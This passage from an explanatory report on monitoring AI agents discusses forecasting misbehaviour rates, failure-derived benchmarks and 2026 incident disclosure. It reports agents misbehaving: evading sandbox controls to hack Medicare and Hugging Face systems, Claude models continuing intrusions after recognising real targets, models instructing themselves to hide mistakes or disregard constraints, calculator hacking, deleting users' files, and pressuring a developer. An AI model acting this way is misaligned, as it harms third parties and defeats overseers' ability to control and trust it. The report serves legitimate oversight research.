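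The first row is the most encouraging, because the simulation forecast the tripled rate of misstatements about tools almost exactly. But common behaviours count most in the loss, and the poor forecast for fabricated facts increased it by slightly more than the forecast for tools reduced it.

Using the previous rates as the forecast gives a developer no warning of a change. The simulation was more accurate than the previous rates in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates moved by a factor of at least 1.5. It was more accurate in only 3 of the 9 steadier categories, which suggests that it adds errors where little has changed. A cautious developer could start from the previous rates and investigate when the simulation forecasts a large change.

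The comparison with difficult prompts was more favourable to the simulation. The researchers converted scores on those prompts into forecast rates by fitting the relationship between the two for earlier models. The simulation had a lower loss in 6 of 9 categories, and the average difference had a p-value of 0.047. However, the researchers do not treat this result as confirmation, because they had corrected a mistake in the competing forecasts after seeing the outcomes. That correction weakened the case for their own method. So did fixing a copying error that had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7.

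### The largest miss

The last row of the table shows what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had searched the web. This first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated audit would have found it before that release if OpenAI had been running the audit then. For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast a fall from 11.0 to 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

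A forecast can fail because the simulated service differs from the real one, or because people now start different conversations. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 in the simulation on conversations from its own release. The forecast error then splits into two factors:

forecast / observed = (forecast / rerun) × (rerun / observed)

The rerun uses the same model and simulated service as the forecast, so the first factor reflects only the use of older conversations. The second factor compares the simulated service with the real one on conversations from the same release.

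With a perfect copy of the service, the largest remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The total error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the simulated service must have contributed a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect the main reason was that the simulated responses were generated with different software from the software that serves users, and they say they have since fixed this. Their explanation is plausible because calculator hacking depends on how the model reaches its browser, but a proper test would require a forecast for a later release.

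The retailer could easily run the same check. Before testing a new model on May's cases, it can replay them with the agent that handled them in May. Suppose the agent issued a refund before an identity check in 0.6% of the real cases but only 0.1% of the replayed ones. The agent has not changed, so the difference comes from the replay. Perhaps the test copy of the identity service never times out.

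### Rates that move during a release

Williams and colleagues also tracked weekly rates while a single model was in use. For the typical category, these rates varied more within one release than between releases. The difference between releases was larger than the variation within a release only for the categories with the largest changes.

Part of this variation arose because OpenAI updated the models' standing instructions and made other adjustments during each release. The rest may reflect changes in what people asked. The observed rate that a forecast is compared with therefore depends on when it is measured. GPT-5.4's rates came from two weeks in March, and two weeks in May might have given different ones. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones would have worked better.

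### Whether a model can recognise the simulation

Real conversations should contain few of the clues that reveal a test. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2. Separate copies of the model read whole conversations and classified each as real use or a test. Two other monitors read the model's written reasoning, one looking for statements that the model was in an alignment test and the other for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone is overseeing or grading it.

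| Measure | Real traffic | Simulated traffic | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests, none in capability tests |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The traditional tests included SWE-bench, a mathematics exam and scenarios designed to elicit deception from a model. Most were recognizable as tests from obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations that the detector misclassified as tests involved homework or people trying out what the model could do.

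These results are strong evidence that replayed chats look like ordinary chats, but weaker evidence that this would hold in a forecast for a new model, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had begun itself. In a real forecast, the new model continues conversations that contain its predecessor's replies, and it might detect that it did not write them.

Models that recognise a test also do not always behave better in it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports a later study in which models with high rates of metagaming respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising and thinks what a model believes the test is about may help explain it. Test scores can therefore be too low as well as too high. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in use, so the test remained useful for comparing them.

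### Simulating an agent's tools

To replay a chat, a developer mainly needs the text, but an agent's next response may involve hundreds of tool calls whose results depend on files, databases and websites that have changed since the original run. Recreating those conditions exactly is often impractical. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would be worse, because it could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. If the retailer replayed 10,000 cases with the real payment tool, it might issue 10,000 duplicate refunds.

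OpenAI's solution was to have a second model simulate the tools. It tested this on about 120,000 Codex runs by its own staff. GPT-5.4 had produced the original runs, GPT-5.5 was the new model, and another copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. OpenAI gave the simulator four kinds of help, which have close equivalents for the refund agent.

| What the simulator received | What it was for | Refund agent's equivalent |
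|---|---|---|
| The original run | Returning the same result to the same call, including failures | The kettle's order record and the identity service's timeout |
| The code as it stood at the time | Running commands that need no network | A copy of the order database from that day |
| Past tool calls and their results | Showing what real results look like | Earlier replies from the payment company |
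| Read-only access to network services | Finding out what a request would have returned | Permission to read orders but not to pay refunds |

The realism test gave a judge based on GPT-5.4 two continuations of the same opening, one real and one simulated, and required it to pick the real one. When the simulation had no extra help, the judge picked the simulated continuation in 11.6% of pairs. With all four kinds of help, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each kind of help also improved the result on its own.

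A near-perfect score against one judge does not prove that the simulation is perfect. The researchers had spent eight rounds improving the simulator and the judge against each other, and a stronger model might spot differences that GPT-5.4 missed. Misbehaviour rates provide separate evidence. According to OpenAI, when GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding work with simulated tools, it misbehaved at rates close to those in the real runs, just about within the margin of error.

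The simulation also forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. Williams and colleagues do not compare this forecast with GPT-5.5's behaviour after release, so although they have shown that the method can reproduce known behaviour in agents, they have not yet shown that it can predict new behaviour.

### What one response leaves out about long runs

Both the chat and coding simulations stop after one response. Simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments, but the published results provide little evidence about runs in which a new agent makes every decision from the start.

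The early responses in each replayed conversation come from the older model and include its good decisions. Suppose the old refund agent checked a customer's identity in its first response, and the replay starts at her second message. The check is already done, so the test can't show whether the new agent would have skipped it. If the retailer samples only late messages, it could miss a fault that occurs in every new case.

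Small error rates also add up over a long run. The simulation measures the error rate per response only in situations that the old agent created. A new agent that makes an early mistake may end up in situations the old one never reached, where its error rate could be much higher. The tool simulator is also less reliable in those situations, because the original run no longer shows what the tools would have returned. These tests also don't show what happens after an agent has shortened its context several times or worked from its own notes for months.

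### Public conversations for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators usually cannot obtain a company's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried a public substitute, WildChat, a set of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 that users agreed to share in return for free access to ChatGPT. They took about 100,000 of these conversations, had recent OpenAI models rewrite the final response, and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in OpenAI's own traffic.

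The old public chats in WildChat worked surprisingly well. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Tests with WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared in these tests at close to its real rate, although the models in the original chats had never behaved that way.

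An auditor would usually also lack the model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to judge whether a model is misleading someone. Without it, the average error for misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though this could be due to chance. But Sheahan and Carroll found that errors for one category, concealed uncertainty, roughly tripled.

WildChat is much less useful for testing agents. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely connected with agents' work than for the rest. This must be a different kind of ratio from their average error of 3.6 times across all misalignment categories, because six errors that large would have pushed the average far higher. The exact figure is therefore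 doubtful, but it makes sense that errors are larger for these categories, because a collection of chats from 2023 contains hardly any refunds, file edits or failed tool calls.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies by having GPT-5.4 look for any misaligned behaviour in 10,000 responses from each. For the 11 models that also appeared in a ranking based on Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic, the two orders were nearly identical. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. They got almost the same order with a different judge, but it was also an OpenAI model, so this does little to address the concern.

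Outside evaluators who use WildChat also cannot carry out the fifth step. They can make a forecast, but they cannot look up the real rates, which Sheahan and Carroll used to measure their errors.

### Turning failures into tests with TraceDance

Deployment simulation samples ordinary use to estimate how often a model will misbehave. A team that already knows about a failure may have a narrower question, which is whether another model would handle the same situation better. In *TraceDance* (September 2026), Min, Zhang and colleagues at ByteDance and the University of Illinois Chicago describe a system that finds past examples of a failure and turns them into a benchmark.

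A developer starts by describing the unwanted behaviour in ordinary language, such as "issues a refund after the identity check fails". The system then works in four stages:

1. **Retrieval.** A program scans all the traces for signs of the behaviour, such as an error message or tool calls in the wrong order. This needs no language model, so it is cheap.
2. **Confirmation.** A small, fast model reads only the cases that the program found and checks whether the behaviour really occurred.
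3. **Cutting.** The system cuts each confirmed trace just before the decision that went wrong, and removes the original model's private reasoning.
4. **Grading.** The model under test writes the next turn. Three judge models score it from 0 to 5 against written criteria, and it passes if the average is at least 4. Nothing it proposes is carried out.

Where the developer cuts the record depends on which decision they want to test. The kettle case, in which the identity service timed out and the agent paid anyway, could provide three different tests.

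| Decision | Position of the cut | Good next turn in the kettle case |
|---|---|---|
| What action to take | Before the agent issues the refund | Repeat the identity check |
| How to respond to a failure | Straight after the timeout | Try again, or pass the case to staff |
| What to claim about the work | Before the final message to the customer | Say that the refund went out without a completed check |

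Retrieval is the hardest stage. For one query, Min and colleagues wanted cases where a coding agent had installed a new package but never added it to the project's list of required packages. The first version of the search program looked for a later edit to that list, so it mostly selected agents that eventually added the package. The system's reviewing model detected the mistake, and the revised program matched 32 sessions instead of 3.

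A search program also misses failures that leave no recognisable sign. To estimate how many, the researchers had a model read several hundred sessions and checked whether the program found the same cases. The program found all 8 cases of one behaviour, but only 42 of 67 cases in which an agent gave false reassurance. In many of the missed cases, a user had pointed out a problem but no tool had reported an error.

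With a budget of 10 million tokens for each of three test queries, the method confirmed an average of 57 sessions, compared with 37 for a keyword search and 17 for direct reading by a model.

### What the benchmarks found

Min and colleagues had 252,557 sessions from six weeks of real use, about 75,000 from Claude Code and 177,000 from OpenClaw, an agent for personal and office tasks. Most ran on ByteDance's own Doubao models. From these sessions, the system built 107 benchmarks containing 4,125 test cases. It completed 102 of the 107 requests that it should have been able to fulfil. (The two 107s are a coincidence, since five of the completed requests each produced two benchmarks.)

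Nine recent models passed 26.7% of the tests on average, from 22.9% for Qwen3.7-Max to 33.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. Average pass rates varied much more between behaviours than between models. Models passed 67.9% of tests that required a correctly formed tool call, but only 8.1% of those that required a check before going ahead. When a background job had failed, they asked to see its error log before making changes or trying again only 0.6% of the time.

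The models' ranking also depended on the behaviour being tested. Kimi-K3 scored ten points below Claude Opus 4.8 overall, but it passed 57.8% of the tests on following the instructions in an error message, while Opus passed 27.8%. The retailer should therefore choose a model by its results on the failures that would cost it money.

Two human reviewers checked each case in a sample of 100 test cases. In 84 cases, both agreed that the original agent had shown the requested behaviour. On those 84, the judge models' verdicts matched the reviewers' 81% of the time, as often as the two reviewers agreed with each other.

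That sounds reassuring, but the reviewers passed only 16.7% of responses. A grader that failed everything would have matched them 83% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two reviewers who each passed 16.7% of responses at random would agree 0.833² + 0.167², or about 72%, of the time. The reviewers' kappa was therefore (0.81 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72), or about 0.31 using unrounded figures, where 1 is perfect agreement. The judges' kappa against the reviewers was 0.40. The judges did at least as well as a second person would have, but people disagreed a good deal about what should pass. The most common complaint was that the boundaries between neighbouring scores were unclear. The judges also scored more leniently, averaging 2.46 against the reviewers' 1.68, so human graders would probably have put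 the pass rate below 26.7%.

### Why a 26.7% pass rate does not mean 73.3% failures in use

Every test comes from a case where a real agent made a mistake. Suppose 100 of the retailer's 100,000 cases last month included an unchecked refund, and the retailer turns all 100 into tests. If a new model repeats the mistake in 73 of them, those failures represent about 0.07% of the month's traffic. The tests don't measure how the new model handles the other 99,900 cases, where it may make mistakes that the old one did not.

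The criteria are also strict. Of the responses that failed, 38.1% showed the unwanted behaviour, 57.0% avoided it but did not do everything required, and the rest were unclear. Therefore, only about 28% of all responses (73.3% × 38.1%) repeated the kind of mistake being tested.

In one published case, a scheduled job for checking share prices could not install a software package, and the error message recommended creating a separate environment for it. Kimi-K3 created one immediately and scored 4.33. Claude Opus 4.8 first checked whether the package was already available and scored 2.00. That check was probably unnecessary, but it was harmless, and Opus might have applied the right fix one step later. TraceDance grades only the next turn, so the score could not reflect whether Opus would have done so.

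Lowering the pass mark to an average score of 3 would also raise the pass rate for tests that required a prior check from 8.1% to 26.8%. The order of the four groups of behaviours stayed the same under every pass mark that Min and colleagues tried, so comparisons between behaviours are more trustworthy than the percentages.

A team that uses such tests to judge a new version should also run the old agent on them and compare the results. The old agent would not fail every test again, because some of its original mistakes happened by chance. If the retailer assumed that the old agent would score zero, almost any new version would look like an improvement.

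### Rare failures and new uses

A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. Unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour have to be more common than that to be found. In the GPT-5.4 study, the researchers assumed that the audit would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. They could be confident of ten appearances only if the true rate was at least about one in 35,000. The audit found no new kind, but the evidence that it detects misbehaviour it should catch comes mainly from one fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking.

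TraceDance can search far more records for a rare failure if the failure leaves a sign that a program can recognise. By default, it needs at least five confirmed cases to build a benchmark, so a single catastrophic refund would not be enough, but the retailer could turn that trace into a test by hand. Neither method replaces deliberate attempts to make an agent fail, and OpenAI still uses these alongside its simulations.

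Old conversations also can't show how an agent will handle new uses. If the retailer lets its agent offer exchanges next month, none of this month's cases will show how it handles them. A more capable model may also attract harder requests. Williams and colleagues found that using older conversations caused only moderate errors across the GPT-5 series, but they warn that this may not hold after a large change in what a model can do. TraceDance is even more limited because it tests only for mistakes that earlier agents made, while deployment simulation can also reveal new mistakes in old situations.

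### The developer's own graders and data

OpenAI uses the same grader for the forecast and for the check after release, which makes the two rates comparable but can hide an error that affects both. If the grader misses half of all misstatements about tools, the forecast and the observed rate can match while both are half the true rate. A match therefore shows that the simulation resembles real use in the behavior the grader detects. Confirming the grader's accuracy still requires comparing its results with human labels. Several categories also depend on the model's written reasoning revealing its intentions.

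The companies also hold the evidence. OpenAI chose the categories, ran the simulation, wrote the graders and owns the conversations. It registered its forecasts publicly in advance, which made them harder to adjust afterwards. Outsiders can see that the comparison with previous rates was unfavourable, but they cannot regrade the conversations. Min and colleagues cannot release ByteDance's traces, so other researchers can apply the method to their own records but cannot rebuild the 107 benchmarks. Two of the nine models they compared also served as judges. One of these, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave its own answers a relative advantage of 0.22 points out of 5, though leaving it out of the panel did not change its rank.

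The retailer has the advantage of owning its agent's records. It could replay 10,000 recent cases before each update and turn past failures into a growing set of tests. Both require the full text of messages and tool results. If the retailer deletes message text after 90 days, it has that long to find a failure, remove the personal details and save the case as a test.

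## What incidents show about monitoring

A near miss is an event in which an agent broke a rule or exceeded its permissions and could have caused harm but did not. The unchecked kettle refund was a near miss because the customer was genuine. If an impostor had collected the £38, it would have been an incident, in which an agent's actions harm someone or give it access to systems it had no right to use. Often only luck separates the two. OpenAI describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-5.6 Sol made a server holding material for a cyberattack reachable from the public internet. The set-up did not work, and there is no evidence that any outside system contacted it.

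Four intervals show how well people handled an incident: the time from the event to detection, to containment, to notification of those affected, and to public disclosure. Detection here means that someone recognised the problem, which can happen much later than the first alert. Containment means that someone stopped the agent or closed the weakness it used. The table applies these intervals to three cases from 2026.

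| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face | Anthropic's evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the clock | 19 June | 11 July | Some time in April |
| Setting | Internal test | Internal test | Test run with an outside partner |
| First to notice | OpenAI, in a later review | Hugging Face | Anthropic, in a later review |
| Detection | At most 54 days | At most 5 days for Hugging Face, 9 for OpenAI | 85 to 114 days |
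| Containment | 88 days | At most 5 days for Hugging Face, 8 to 18 for OpenAI | 84 to 113 days |
| Notification | 83 days | 9 days | 88 to 117 days |
| Public disclosure | 97 days | 5 days by Hugging Face, 10 by OpenAI | 91 to 120 days |

### The Medicare portal

In June, an OpenAI agent running without the usual safeguards of a public model got into non-public parts of a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It was researching public spending on medicines for an internal evaluation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The breach happened early on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI's warning came 83 days later. A count of 84 days mixes the American date of the breach with the Australian date of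 the warning.

OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching billions of past training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, 29 days later. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI attributed this gap to "validating and investigating the facts". The email went to a mailbox for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September. A company could reasonably treat notification as complete only when someone able to act confirms that they have read the message.

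OpenAI's records showed that the agent had read internal files and settings, listed other files and written a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Services Australia searched its logs to check that the activity went no further, but its systems had missed the breach in June. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's inquiry will examine why. The best evidence that no patient records leaked is ITPro's report that the portal does not hold any.

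### The Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how the agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then used login details found online to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for answers to their test tasks.

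Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, through a combination of security signals that its monitoring sorts with a language model. It published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI found evidence that its agents might be responsible only on 20 July, after an alert about its own systems.

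Hugging Face used a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions to reconstruct the timeline and identify which credentials the intruder had touched, but it couldn't tell which model was involved. OpenAI could see its agents' side of the events. The two companies connected their investigations when OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Both investigations had also found the same account at another company. Agent IDs might not have helped, because the agents were using other people's credentials.

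OpenAI had received several earlier warnings. OpenAI acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to the same kind of hacking test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after another alert, staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again the next day.

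OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The alert would have prevented the breach only if the team had stopped the test, which the on-call staff chose not to do in June. OpenAI is also building a system that ends a test automatically if nobody responds to an alert. That system would not have helped on 27 June, because staff did respond but misjudged how serious the activity was.

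Outside checks of this history are limited. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed the agents' behaviour, but a letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026), citing The New York Times, states that OpenAI gave the reviewers data from only one week of the operation. One week can't cover both the warnings in May and June and the breach in July.

### Anthropic's evaluations

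OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on 23 July, and Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests that day, before it had confirmed any breach. By the next day it had found six runs in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. It sent notices to all three on 27 July. Two of them had not noticed anything, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account on 30 July.

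The tests were supposed to be sealed off, and Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. In one case, software Claude published ran on 15 real computers in about an hour, before the public registry's own security system removed it.

Anthropic's transcripts contain the models' written reasoning, which an ordinary security log would not. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real and carried on. In two of those, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. A newer research model, working on a different target, stopped when it recognised that the target was real. Anthropic points out that three uncontrolled cases can't establish that newer models behave better.

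Both developers' later reviews depended on old records. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 90 days, as the retailer might delete its message text, it might have lost the earliest cases.

### Incidents in ordinary use

All three cases came from tests, although they affected real organisations. Public evidence about agents in customer use is more limited. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, summarises news reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted several developers' files and databases without permission. The entry is AI-generated. It is useful evidence that such complaints exist, but weak evidence about their cause or frequency. An investigator would need the developers' own traces to calculate the four intervals.

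Lost files are hard to miss, but mistaken refunds can easily go unreported. Developers, by contrast, keep full transcripts of their tests and can search them all at once. The best-documented incidents therefore come mostly from testing, but this doesn't mean most incidents happen there.

Tests can also overstate the risk in ordinary use, because developers switch off safeguards to measure what a model can do. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises the systems around it during hacking tasks. According to the technical report, the instructions and harness used in ChatGPT can reduce this tendency by a factor of more than 100. The figure comes from OpenAI's own test of one kind of task, so it provides little evidence about other failures, such as mistaken refunds.

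Outsiders have also noticed agents' behaviour before the developer disclosed it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. A moderator spotted the traffic in June. OpenAI acknowledged the episode in September, a day after outside researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history.

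As far as the published accounts show, developers' live monitoring did not give the first warning of harm to outsiders in any of these cases. But public incidents underrepresent the successes of live monitoring, because events it stops early seldom become public. Measuring how often monitoring succeeds would also require developers to publish their near misses.

### How long developers take to disclose

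On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six further cases from training and evaluation, and set itself targets for future ones. Any employee can now flag a suspected case. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* explains that OpenAI will publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Larger investigations can take longer, particularly when they involve other organisations. The Medicare breach would probably have belonged in that last group. (The EU's code of practice for AI models also sets reporting deadlines, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that those reports go to authorities and not to the public.)

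The new targets are much shorter than the delays for these six cases. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates that imply OpenAI took 38 days to disclose one case, 69 days for another and 114 days for at least two more. One of the 114-day cases, in which a model uploaded a file to cite it, seems to have happened in October 2025. If so, it went unnoticed for about seven months, and a disclosure target would not shorten that part of the delay.

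Two of the cases also show that the summaries models write to continue long tasks are worth keeping. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) reports that during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, many copies of the model used their summaries to instruct themselves to hide mistakes from the user. In a separate case, OpenAI found 27 summaries in which an unreleased model had inserted unrelated instructions, including some to disregard its normal constraints. A monitor that read only the final answers could easily have missed the instructions in both cases.

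An affected organisation may not want faster public disclosure. After reading about OpenAI's targets, Australian officials worried that the company would announce the Medicare breach before they were ready. Services Australia's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. By then the portal had been offline for three days, so there was less reason for secrecy than there would be while a weakness was still open.

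### What incident databases count

Public databases collect such cases in different ways. People can submit news reports to the AI Incident Database, and editors group reports about the same event into one entry. The Medicare breach is incident 1707, with five reports and the American date of 18 June. Another entry concerns scammers who apparently used AI to impersonate Australian government services. Anyone counting failures by agents would need to separate scams like this from cases like the Medicare breach.

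The OECD monitor uses software to find and classify news stories. It calls an event an incident if AI has caused harm and a hazard if harm is plausible but has not happened. The hazard category is therefore much broader than near misses. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) classifies a company reorganisation as a hazard, although it involved no action by an agent. An entry's date can also be later than both the event and its disclosure. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is dated 1 September, but the breaches happened between April and July and Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July.

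MIT's AI Incident Tracker takes its cases from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to sort them by type of risk, cause and severity of harm. These labels make patterns easier to see, but the tracker won't include any case missing from the original database.

All three depend mainly on what journalists and companies make public. Nobody could have entered the Medicare breach in a public database in July, because nobody outside OpenAI knew about it, and OpenAI may not have known either. The most recent months in any such database will therefore tend to look better than they were. When OpenAI published six old cases on the same day, the number of known incidents jumped, though its agents' behavior had not changed.

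### Why a rising count may hide a falling rate

The number of public incidents equals the number of agent runs multiplied by the share of runs that cause an incident and by the share of those incidents that become public. In this invented example, the count quadruples even though agents become safer.

| | Agent runs | Incidents per million runs | Share made public | Public incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
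| First half of the year | 1 million | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Second half of the year | 4 million | 50 | 20% | 40 |

The incident rate per run halved, but there were four times as many runs and each incident was twice as likely to become public, so the number of public incidents rose. If companies become more secretive, that number can fall while agents become more dangerous.

Anthropic's review is unusual because it gives both the number of breaches and the number of runs. Six breaches in 141,006 runs is about 4.3 per 100,000. If the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1.6 to 9.3 per 100,000, but four of the six breaches came from the same test scenario, so the uncertainty is larger. Anthropic reviewed only test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, so the rate does not apply to its customers' agents.

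### What an incident report should contain

No industry-wide standard sets out what developers should disclose about such cases, as OpenAI acknowledges in a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The 2026 cases suggest some items a report needs. Suppose the retailer's agent skips an identity check and this time pays an impostor. The report might look like this:

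| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Setting | Public use, with the refund limit active |
| Versions | Agent version 14; an engineer removed the block on the order tool on 3 March |
| Timeline, UK time | Refund on 20 March; account holder complains on 2 April; block restored the same day; two more victims told on 6 April |
| Earlier warnings | A weekly report showed a rise in unchecked refunds on 10 March, and nobody investigated |
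| Actions | The identity check timed out; the agent paid anyway and claimed to have confirmed the customer's details |
| Evidence | Complete trace and payment record; nothing that identifies the impostor |
| Scale | 426 of 71,000 refunds in March went out before an identity check; three are known to have gone to impostors |
| Correction | Block restored and a new test added |

A company would probably most like to leave out the earlier warnings. Without them, the retailer's report would describe a fault that lasted 30 days before a customer complained, but would not show that the retailer had evidence of it for the last 23 of those days. If an account of the Hugging Face breach started at 11 July, it would omit the alerts in June and early July, which explain much of what went wrong. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) was able to put those alerts in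 its headline because OpenAI had published them.

The report should also explain how the company looked for other cases. "No evidence of further harm" means much more after a search of all 71,000 refunds than after a search of 50. If the retailer had recorded only the thefts, it would have three cases to learn from instead of 426.

### Turning a confirmed case into a test

The retailer saves the trace, together with the versions, order data and policy text from that day. It then recreates the case in its test system, including the identity service's timeout. The test fails if the agent pays before a successful identity check, whoever the customer is. If the test failed only when the money reached an impostor, an agent could break the rule every time and still pass whenever the customer was genuine.

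Next, the retailer runs the old agent on the test to confirm that the fault reappears. Suppose the old agent skips the check in 20% of runs. Five clean runs with the repaired agent would be weak evidence that the repair worked, because the old agent would produce five clean runs about a third of the time. Fourteen clean runs would be stronger evidence, because the old agent would produce fourteen only about 4% of the time.

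The retailer should also vary the details. In some versions, the identity service might return an error instead of timing out, or the customer might be in a hurry. In others, the identity check should succeed and the claim should be valid, and the agent should pass only if it pays the refund. Without these versions, an agent that refused every refund would get a perfect score.

The retailer could also test its staff by planting several unchecked refunds in its test system, letting the usual alert go out, and timing how long someone takes to recognise the fault and switch off the refund tool. Such an exercise at OpenAI on 27 June might have shown that the agents could keep running even after an alert reached the right people.

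## Who must monitor, and what a finding must trigger

An alarm is useful only if someone has the authority to act on it. Chishti and colleagues, whose release gate for model updates was described earlier, write that "detection alone is not governance". They argue that a company that detects drift still has to decide which changes matter to its service, how much change it will accept, and what happens when a change exceeds that limit. Agents add a further difficulty, because the company that can see a fault is often not the one that can correct it.

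### A double refund that nobody sees whole

Suppose the payment company starts responding to slow refunds with "pending" instead of waiting for a result. The harness, which a separate agent builder supplies, treats every response except "success" as a failure, so it reports to the model that the kettle refund failed. The model's developer has just released a version that is better at working around obstacles. The agent asks the customer for another card and tries again under a new reference number. Both refunds go through, and she receives £76.

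| Party | What it sees | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | A message that a refund failed, then a sensible second attempt | The model, for all its customers at once |
| Agent builder | One failed call and one successful call | How the harness handles "pending" |
| Retailer (deployer) | A closed ticket with one £38 refund | The agent's instructions, permissions and version, and whether to use it at all |
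| Payment company (tool provider) | Two valid refunds with different reference numbers | Its reply codes, and a limit on refunds per order |
| Customer (user) | Two payments of £38 | Nothing in the agent, though she can report the error |
| Regulator | Nothing, unless someone reports it | The rules, and in serious cases whether the system stays in use |

Each company's records look normal by its own standards. The builder could fix the fault most cheaply, but only the retailer loses money, so only the retailer has a strong reason to look. The retailer could find the second payment by comparing its bank statement with its closed tickets. To find the cause, it would need the builder's record of how the harness read "pending" and the payment company's record of when the reply changed. The companies can agree on access to those records, and on advance notice of changes, much more easily before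 they sign the contracts than during an investigation.

Real products divide control in a similar way. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 widely used agents from public information. One is HubSpot's Breeze, which lets businesses build agents by filling in templates. HubSpot can't anticipate every use, and its customers can't inspect the underlying OpenAI model. Control is less divided in OpenAI's own ChatGPT Agent, because one company supplies the model and the harness and can see how people use the product. But OpenAI still has limited control over outside tools and websites.

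People who never chose to use an agent have even less control over it. Free Malaysia Today's *Crucial safety info missing on AI 'agents'* (2026) describes how Scott Shambaugh, a software developer, said an agent had published a "hit piece" to pressure him into accepting its changes to an open-source project. An anonymous person claiming to own the agent later said they had given it only general instructions. Shambaugh could see the harm but could not access the agent's records or switch it off.

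### Decisions from limited release to retirement

The retailer can write down in advance what each kind of finding will trigger. The thresholds below are invented, and a company whose agent books medical appointments would need different ones.

| Decision | Evidence needed | Possible threshold | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
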